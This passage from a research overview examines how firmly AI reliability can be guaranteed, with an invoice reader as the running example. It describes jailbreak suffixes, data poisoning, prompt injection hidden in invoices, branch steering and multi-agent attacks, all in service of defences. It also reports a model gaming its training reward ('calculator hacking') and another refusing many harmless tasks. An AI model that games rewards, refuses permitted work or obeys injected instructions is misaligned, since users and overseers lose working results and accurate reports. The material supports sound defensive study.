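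Importance sampling can also favour inputs on which the model is likely to fail, using the same kind of weighting that Wu and colleagues used for benchmark questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a relative standard error of about 1% with this method, for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.01%, random sampling would need about 100 million cases to reach the same precision.

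Other researchers use a model's internal activations to try to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that treating the activations as independent leads mainly to overestimates. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide an upper bound, because it can sometimes underestimate.

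Outside testers often have no access to a model's weights or activations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only to send prompts and read the answers. They estimate how often a model writes far too much, for example more than 20,000 tokens, by approaching that length in steps:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the tenth that produced the longest answers.
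2. Vary the kept prompts to build a new set of 1,000, all with answers at least as long as the shortest one kept.
3. Repeat until many answers in the set exceed 20,000 tokens, then multiply the shares together.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a high reasoning setting, the successive cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers in the last set exceeded 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This estimate used 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such answer.

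Eshra and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five runs was within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. Their prompts are artificial strings of tokens built with the help of a second model, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to a hundredfold. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in real use.

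The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards failure. Answer length does this, but an invoice reader can misplace a decimal point without first making smaller errors. The company would need a substitute, such as the reader's uncertainty about the amount.

### Bounds from the tree of outputs

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound that holds with certainty for a given prompt. They treat the model's possible outputs as a tree that splits at each step into one branch for every token the model could write next. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way.

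Nazeri and colleagues assume that a harmful text remains harmful whatever follows. Once the search finds a harmful beginning, it can count the probability of that whole branch and look elsewhere. The branches it counts don't overlap, so their total can't exceed the true failure probability. If the search misses some harmful branches, the bound is weaker but still correct. The researchers can therefore use an unproven rule of thumb to decide where to look, favouring branches that are likely and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful text. (The assumption would fail for an invoice reader that writes a wrong total and then corrects itself.)

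The table shows their results at temperature 1, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each method. Direct sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero every time. The upper bounds are Clopper-Pearson limits from the same direct samples.

| Request | Model | Lower bound from the tree | Upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 3 in 100 trillion | 28% |
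| Ingredients of the same explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 10 million | 5.2% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 100 million | 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 2 in 100 million | 12% |

The gaps between the lower and upper bounds are very wide, partly because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 11 to 69 complete answers, which left the upper bounds very loose. The highest lower bound in any run was 1.3 in a million, for the bank question at temperature 0.4, which is just enough to refute a promise of at most one failure in a million on that request. None of the results could support such a promise. For the first three requests, the grader looked for any of three listed words, so a refusal that mentioned one would also have counted as harmful.

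*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error probability from both sides by also tracking acceptable answers. Suppose a search of the invoice reader's possible outputs shows that it gives the right amount with probability 97% and the subtotal, which is wrong, with probability 2%, leaving 1% unexplored. The error probability is then between 2% and 3%, with no sampling error.

BEAVER always explores the most likely unresolved branch next. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every branch above a chosen probability with fewer calls to the model. Many unlikely branches can still add up to a large probability. In their worked example, a model writes a command to list the files in a folder. After eight calls, each unresolved branch had a probability of at most 8%, but together they had 33%, so the chance of a dangerous command was between 9% and 42%.

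They then tested five open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke failures. The table combines the five models, so each row covers 1,500 model-prompt pairs.

| Failure | Longest answer | Certainly above 10% | Certainly at most 10% | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing a private email address | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 |
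| Writing insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Writing toxic text | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 |

These are real upper bounds, but a limit of 10% is 100,000 times looser than one in a million. The program also left up to 1% of the probability unexplored at each step to save memory, which matters little for a 10% limit but is far too much for a limit of one in a million. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, and its results apply only at temperature 1 and up to the stated answer length.

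Longer answers are harder to certify because the number of branches grows so quickly. Even a refusal can be hard to certify, since a model can phrase it in a huge number of ways. In a test of the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the model decided in its written reasoning to refuse a toxic request 301 times. Wadhwa and colleagues could certify the answer that followed as safe in only one of those cases, and most of the others stayed undecided.

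An invoice reader that returns only a number suits this method much better. If it gives the right amount with probability 99.99995%, following that one branch shows that its error probability on that invoice is at most five in ten million. But someone must already know the right amount in order to mark the branch as correct, so the company can do this only with test invoices.

To draw conclusions about new invoices, the company again has to count results on a random sample. If 299 randomly drawn invoices each have a certified error probability of at most one in a million, the company can be 95% confident that at least 99% of new invoices do too, but the remaining 1% could fail every time. The tree can rule out rare errors spread thinly over every invoice, like reader B's, but finding rare invoices that always fail, like reader A's, still takes a very large sample.

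### Forecasts for a larger scale

A developer might also extrapolate a trend from a small test to the scale of real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test request produces a harmful answer, even if no such answer has appeared. They then predict the highest such probability in a much larger set of requests.

In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer by a constant factor below one. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The natural logarithm goes from −9.2 to −6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Applying it twice more gives a chance of about 2% for the worst request in 100,000.

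If the probabilities have a particular type of tail, this pattern follows from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The researchers fit the trend to only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast considerably. They also assume that requests in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, which would not hold if people adapted their requests to the model.

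Forecasts of misuse that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, so they cannot serve as upper bounds with 95% confidence.

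Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They never forecast to more than 1,000 times the number of requests tested, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would be untested.

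Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates and accurately predicted the worst cases among held-out requests. However, they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, so both parts probably contained versions of the same request. That makes predicting responses easier than it would be for new requests.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next answer, and used graders to count how often it misbehaved. After the release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

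The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed in use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main predictions before looking at the outcomes. For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were more accurate than assuming that the rate would stay the same. They were also more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half.

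The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

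The researchers set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, roughly the lowest failure rate that 100,000 conversations without a failure could rule out. At a million requests a day, a failure just below that threshold would still occur about 30 times a day. The study also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so it would not have covered most invoices.

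To base a promise on such a forecast, a company would need a margin larger than any plausible error. With a 21-fold margin, a forecast would have to be below 0.048% to support a limit of 1%, and the next forecast could be off by more than a factor of 21.

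## Can a guarantee hold against an attacker?

A company might test its invoice reader on 3 million ordinary invoices without finding an error. That supports an error rate of at most one in a million on ordinary invoices, but it is no evidence about the invoices a dishonest supplier could write. Suppose each invoice has a 20-character reference field. With 95 printable characters, the field can hold about 3.6 × 10³⁹ different strings. If one string in a trillion makes the reader return ten times the amount due, random testing will almost certainly miss them all, but a supplier could search for any of about 3.6 × 10²⁷ such strings.

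An average-case guarantee can't cover this supplier, because exchangeability fails when someone chooses inputs because they cause errors. A worst-case guarantee has to limit r(x), the chance of an error, for every input x the attacker could choose. The company must therefore specify what the attacker can change, which might be a few words, the whole invoice or the reader's training data. If the system makes random choices, it has to make them after the attacker has committed to an input. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) note in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* that defences without certificates have often failed soon after release, once attackers adapted to them.

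### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing is a way to certify that small changes to a text can't alter a model's decision. Suppose a model reads a supplier's 20-word note and decides whether the note asks for a change of bank details.

1. The system picks 4 of the 20 words at random and hides the other 16. It may fill the gaps with plausible words.
2. The model makes its decision from this altered copy.
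3. The system repeats this many times and returns the decision with the most votes.

Now suppose an attacker changes d of the n words, and each copy keeps s of them. If a copy hides all the changed words, it is the same as it would have been without the attack, so its vote is the same too. The attacker can influence only the copies that keep at least one changed word. Their share is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

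A winning decision with a share p of the votes still wins a two-way vote if p − Δ is above one half. In the example, Δ is 20% for one changed word, 37% for two and 51% for three. With p at 90%, two changed words can't flip the decision. The certified radius is the largest number of changes that can't flip it. The system estimates p from a sample of copies, so it uses the Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence.

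Hiding more words gives a larger radius but leaves the model with less information. If each copy kept only two words, a 90% vote would certify four changes. Smoothing therefore works well for decisions that many words support. It works poorly for the amount due, because an invoice may state the amount only once, and 80% of the copies in the example would hide it.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts smoothing to synonym changes. The system cuts a text to its most important words and makes copies by filling the gaps with synonyms. It then discards copies whose meaning has drifted from the main group and takes the vote among the rest. The tests used GPT-3.5, a very old model, with 2,000 texts per task and 1,000 copies of each text. The table gives the average certified radius in words.

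| Task | Hiding words without refilling | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| News articles, by topic | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.80 | 1.16 |

These radii are small, and they depend on assumptions that an attacker could break. The researchers multiply Δ by a factor γ, the highest chance that a decision changes when a copy keeps a changed word. Setting γ to 1 would always be safe, but they set it to roughly the winning share of the vote, which assumes that the model's decision is nearly independent of whether a copy keeps a changed word. Their proof also treats two copies as identical whenever both hide all the changed words. This assumption can fail if the system fills a gap with a synonym of the hidden word, since the attacker chose that word. The radii are therefore closer to estimates than to proven limits. In a separate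 test on an old open model, two standard automated attacks still succeeded on 27% to 41% of texts.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) uses voting to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. It targets attacks that add a long string of characters, called a suffix, to the end of the request. The system makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and collects the model's responses. A classifier marks each response as harmful or harmless, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority.

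A suffix can be 100 characters long, far more than word-hiding could certify. SmoothLLM's certificate instead assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working whenever k or more of its characters change. It is then simple to calculate the chance that a randomly altered copy of the prompt changes at least k of those characters, and the chance that the majority of responses are harmless.

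Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell gradually and levelled off above zero. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, in which a suffix still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The chance that one copy defeats the attack is then at least

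(1 − ε) × (chance that at least k suffix characters change)

Kumarappan and Mehrotra work through a case in which the prompt has 240 characters, with a 100-character suffix, and the system changes 24 characters per copy. Their measurements show that six changes to the suffix reduce the attack's success rate to 5%. At least six of the 24 changes land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so each copy defeats the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. They recommend ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack, but by their formula a vote among ten copies would fail only about twice in 100,000 attacks.

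That figure is too optimistic to rely on, because the formula needs the 5% to hold for each suffix, and it is an average over many prompts. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives almost any change and the others never survive six. The average is still 5%, but the vote never stops the resistant suffixes, just as repeated runs don't help reader A with the invoices it always gets wrong, so the attack succeeds about 5% of the time however many copies the system makes. The certificate also assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the random changes.

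A certified radius leaves out much of what an attacker can do. It usually limits how many words or characters are replaced, so inserting one word at the start of a text can shift every later position and exceed the radius. It also doesn't cover a wholly rewritten prompt. For example, a dishonest supplier writes the entire invoice, so there may be no honest original for it to resemble. The certificate also only shows that the decision stays the same, which is little use if the decision was already wrong.

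### A bound that holds for every prompt

Emde and colleagues avoid measuring the distance between prompts by bounding the output instead. Their method, domain certification, is for a system that should stay on one subject, such as a medical chatbot that shouldn't give advice on tax fraud. Let L(y|x) be the probability that a model answers prompt x with the text y. The researchers define two certificates:

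- **Atomic certificate.** For one text y, L(y|x) is at most ε_y for every possible prompt x.
- **Domain certificate.** For every text y in a set F of forbidden texts, L(y|x) is at most ε for every possible prompt x.

To get these certificates, they add a second, much smaller language model, the guide, which they train only on texts about the permitted subject. The guide assigns a probability G(y) to each text without seeing the prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

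1. The main model draws an answer y, which has N tokens.
2. The system computes log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)), which measures how much more likely the answer is under the main model than under the guide.
3. If the result is at most kN, the system returns the answer. The developer chooses k, the allowance in bits per token.
4. Otherwise it draws another answer. After T failed tries, it abstains.

The proof is short. To return y on a given try, the system must first draw it, which happens with probability L(y|x). It then accepts y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). So each try returns y with probability at most 2^(kN)·G(y), and adding up the T tries gives

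probability of returning y ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound. An attacker can change L(y|x) by rewriting the prompt, but can't change G(y), because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input. The bound therefore holds for every prompt, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose k is 6 bits per token, and the guide gives each token of a 20-token forbidden answer an average probability of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits per token. Then G(y) is 2^−200, and with one try the bound is 2^120 × 2^−200 = 2^−80, or about 8 × 10^−25. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model certain to write this answer, the ratio is 200 bits, which exceeds the allowance of 120, so the system rejects the answer. The system accepts the answer only under prompts that make the main model extremely unlikely to write it.

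If a permitted answer takes 5 bits per token under the guide, its bound is above 1 and doesn't restrict it. The bound is weaker for short forbidden answers. With the same 6 and 10 bits per token, a two-token answer has a bound of 2^−8, or one in 256.

The bound applies to one exact text at a time. A developer would prefer a limit on the chance of any forbidden answer, but adding up the bounds soon gives a total too high to be useful. If a forbidden answer has 20 tokens and each could be any of 16 alternatives, there are 16^20, or 2^80, versions of it. If each version has a bound of 2^−80, the total is 1, which is no limit at all because every probability is at most 1. Emde and colleagues therefore report the highest bound among a finite sample of forbidden texts. Texts outside the sample may have higher bounds.

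They give the example of a service that receives 10 requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and whose developer can tolerate one forbidden response a year. They suggest an ε of about one in a billion, which is small enough for any single forbidden text. For a list of 1,000 such texts, ε would need to be several hundred times smaller to keep the expected total to one a year.

They tested VALID on three subjects, with main models that are now old.

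| Permitted subject | Main model | Guide's parameters | Forbidden texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | Film reviews, other general texts and an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | News on other subjects and the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on other subjects |

When the researchers set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, at least 95% of the forbidden texts had bounds below one in 10 billion. Stricter limits lowered the score on the medical benchmark PubMedQA, from 73.4% for the unrestricted model to 66.7% with a limit of one in 100,000 for every forbidden text in the sample, and to 47.7% with a limit of one in 10 billion. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and the system also accepted a correct written answer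 from the benchmark, so the scores don't directly measure how often the system would write a good answer itself.

The guide is not given the prompt, which also limits what it can catch. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a good answer about filing a report but terrible advice about showering. VALID could stop an invoice reader from writing an essay, but a guide trained on amounts would probably assign similar likelihoods to 715,225.00 and 71,522.50, so the certificate would not make the amount any more likely to be right.

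### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also tamper with the examples a model learns from. A company that trains a model to read invoices could include old invoices that a dishonest supplier wrote to corrupt the training. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divide the training examples into separate parts, train a model on each part and let the models vote. Each example affects only one model, so an attacker who alters k examples can change at most k votes. Each changed vote can cut the leading answer's margin over the runner-up by at most two, so the result is safe if the leader is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes.

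Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between stability, where the attacker can't change the output at all, and validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 260 of 500 models vote for the right amount, 240 for the subtotal and none for ten times the right amount. Altering ten examples could make the subtotal win. To make the tenfold amount win, the attacker would have to take votes from both of the other answers, which requires altering at least 167 examples. A company that mainly fears large overpayments could therefore get a much stronger certificate for validity than for stability.

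The researchers tested this on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would need to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, so many of its certified choices may have been wrong. Without the extra training, it chose the right tool 40% of the time. Running all 500 models in turn on one chip took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but still require the computation for all 500.

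Longer outputs are harder to certify because a change to one token affects all the later ones. In another experiment, 20 models voted on each token of a chatbot's response. With the best voting rule, an average of about the first eight tokens were guaranteed to stay the same if one training example was altered, and about one token if nine were altered. The certificates cover only the data used for the extra training. All the voting models start from the same pre-trained model, so poison in its original training data could affect every vote.

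### Separating instructions from data

A system that reads invoices might also pay them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as a line in an invoice telling it to pay a different account. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps such lines away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* For an invoice, it would work like this:

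1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that gets the amount from the invoice, looks up the supplier's account in the company's records and makes the payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. It can also enforce policies, such as refusing any payment to an account number that came from an invoice.

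The resulting guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that the system can take only the actions in the plan, whatever the invoice contains. It doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack. But the second model can still misread the amount, or a hidden instruction can make it return a false one, and the system will then pay the correct supplier the wrong amount.

An attacker can also influence which part of the plan the system follows. If the plan is to use the amount in the supplier's email whenever the invoice is illegible, a supplier can send an illegible invoice and a false email. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a fake button can lead the agent to a malicious website without adding any step to the plan. Because the planner can't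 see the screen, its plans have to cover many possible situations. They averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for simpler tasks with text-based tools. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss the influence of a secret that causes the program to skip a step. They built an alternative whose tracking rules have a machine-checked proof. On a set of banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof doesn't rule out every successful attack, partly because a program can mark untrusted data as trusted.

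Connecting several protected agents can undo the protection. Suppose one agent reads invoices, a second coordinates the work and a third makes payments. If the coordinator copies text from an invoice into its instructions to the payment agent, the payment agent's planner treats that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on three agents, each protected by CaMeL. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. *SPA* (2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that store results between requests. It labels stored data so that later plans remain subject to the same restrictions.

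Agents complete fewer tasks with all this protection. The table shows results from Peters-Gill and colleagues for 97 office tasks and 112 tasks about industrial equipment, with no attack under way.

| Model | Office tasks, unprotected | Office tasks, multi-CaMeL | Industrial tasks, unprotected | Industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 52.6% | 88.4% | 67.9% |
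| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 64.3% | 26.8% |

Fable 5's office scores are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Of the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without protection and 84.4% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the other failures occurred because the planner had to fix its program before seeing any data, and the data then required a step the program didn't include. The two strongest models generally lost less performance than the others, so newer models may lose even less.

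These tests used no policies on data, which can greatly reduce the number of tasks a system completes. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Results also vary widely between studies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to other approaches. But in a test by the developers of a rival design, *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in that test, the best result of the systems compared.

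In the multi-agent tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but those attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt succeeded against every frontier model tested. The benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to decide whether CaMeL's protection is worth losing a fifth of a company's office tasks.

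## Can performance be proved instead of sampled?

A score on sampled invoices supports a claim about other invoices only with some chance of error, and only while the source of the invoices stays the same. A mathematical proof covers every input that fits its assumptions, so it needs no sample and no allowance δ for an unlucky one.

A company might want a proof about the model itself, for example that the invoice reader is right on at least 99% of all possible invoices of some kind. Or it might want a proof about a single output, for example that a program the model wrote does what it should. Researchers have proved overall accuracy figures only for tiny models, but large models already write many programs and mathematical arguments whose proofs a computer can check.

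### Proving a model's accuracy

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It had one layer, and its task was to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of all possible lists of four numbers.

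Each proof consists of a program that computes an accuracy figure from a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the required runs by 64, so lists of ten numbers would take more than a billion billion runs.

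A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the model works. Gross and colleagues got this knowledge from mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a network's weights into steps a person can follow. Their model gives each number in the list a share of its attention and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, so the model returns 50.

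Attention is a kind of weighted average, so the model can't do worse on a mixed list than on the worst of certain simpler lists. For 12, 50, 31, 20, the simpler lists keep the largest number (50) and the last one (20), and fill the other places without using both 12 and 31. If the model is right on all of these, it is right on the original. The proof then needs to check only about 87,000 combinations of largest, last and third number, each in a few versions. It guarantees 95.3% rather than 99.92% because it also assumes the worst order of the numbers and counts any list it can't confirm as an error.

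The researchers tried 102 strategies in all. The table shows some of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Simpler lists | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers treated as a group | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with separate worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same as the 70.2% proof, with a cruder error limit for one minor component | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

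The bound in the fourth row is so loose because its proof takes the worst case of each part of the network separately. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But the minimum is 0 for the first part alone and −10 for the second, so adding them proves only that the total is at least −10. The 70.2% proof avoids much of this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

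Sampling is still the better way to find out how accurate such a model is. A random sample of 10,000 lists would contain about eight errors, which supports an accuracy of at least 99.86% with 95% confidence. The proof guarantees only 95.3%, but it can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample. The proof also tests the researchers' explanation of how the model works. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for models that fitted that explanation more closely.

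### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues expect accumulating errors to be a major obstacle to proofs about larger models. Any explanation of a network leaves out small details that look like noise. If nobody knows how these details interact, a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the score in the worst direction. With 100 details that can each shift a score by 0.01, the worst total is 1, while the typical total is about 0.1 if their signs are random. With 10,000 details, the worst total is 100 and the typical one is 1.

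This happened even in the one-layer model. The matrix that sets the attention shares is a product of four others, and a simple approximation of that product had only a small error. When the researchers approximated the four factors separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out.

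Several later papers have taken up the method and extended it to other small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it as a way to judge how accurate and how simple an explanation is. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that combine two items by a fixed rule, much like adding hours on a clock. For a substantial fraction of these networks, the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy. The proofs were also shorter and tighter than those based on earlier explanations of the same networks, which suggests that the earlier explanations were incomplete.

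Another response is to reason about how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. Gross and colleagues proposed this, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their work, has pursued it. The Center's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating a network's average loss from its weights, without running any inputs. The method needs much less computation than sampling for the same precision. So far it works for wide, untrained networks with random weights. It also produces an estimate, not a bound, so it could not support a guarantee by itself.

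### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Neural network verification usually addresses the narrower question of whether an output stays right for every input in a small region. For the invoice reader, the region might be every version of one scan in which each pixel is at most 1% brighter or darker. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round of an annual contest between verification programs.

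A typical verifier starts with the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network can take. If the right answer still scores highest in the worst case, the proof is complete. Often the ranges are too wide to show this, because the verifier has again taken separate worst cases for values that depend on the same input. It then splits the problem into smaller cases, such as one with a unit switched on and one with it off, and bounds each separately. Splitting eventually settles every question for common kinds of network, but 50 splits can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, needs fewer splits because it tracks how each unit varies with the inputs instead of keeping only a range.

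The 2026 networks ranged from about 100 parameters (or weights) to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same network as the largest a year earlier. Parameter counts somewhat overstate what the verifiers can handle, since one network with up to 67 million parameters has only two inputs, and some of the VGG-16 questions vary a single pixel.

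Transformers are harder to verify, so the designers kept the two networks in the contest's main transformer benchmark small. The networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The 27-billion-parameter model in the OCBC invoice experiment is more than 350,000 times as large, though it counts as small for a language model.

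Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this involves a tradeoff. The table shows results for four image classifiers from the contest report, each tested on 10,000 images. The second column gives the largest change allowed to each pixel, in steps of brightness out of 255.

| Network and images | Change allowed | Right on unaltered images | Proved right under every such change | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
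|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Standard, TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These are worst-case guarantees for the images tested. People would not notice changes of one or two steps, yet the best network provably keeps its answer on only two-thirds of the images. Because some cases are undecided, the wide network's true figure could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%, so nobody can tell yet which is more robust.

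A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The contest gives 10 points for a correct result and takes away 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with known answers to catch faulty verifiers. These checks matter more now that AI writes some verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second among 13 programs, was built over two months with Claude Code. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round, so a case very close to the limit can pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network.

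In safeNLP, the contest's only language benchmark, the proof covers a classifier but not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, uses them to sort the sentences, for example into those that ask whether the user is talking to a robot and those that don't. The designers reword a sentence many times and draw the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A new rewording may land outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

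For a full language model, the nearest equivalent is the output tree that Wadhwa and colleagues search one prompt at a time. To generalize beyond individual prompts, they treated their 300 privacy prompts as a random sample of requests with a hostile instruction attached. They found with 95% confidence that, for each model tested, at least 42% of such requests have more than a 10% chance of making it reveal a private email address. Such a result can show that a model is unsafe, but it again comes with a confidence level because the prompts are a sample.

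### Guaranteeing the form of an answer

A property of an output is much easier to guarantee than a property of the model that wrote it. In constrained decoding, the developer writes a grammar for valid answers, such as digits, a decimal point and two more digits. Before the model picks each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the model finishes within the length limit, the answer always has the right form, whatever the invoice contains.

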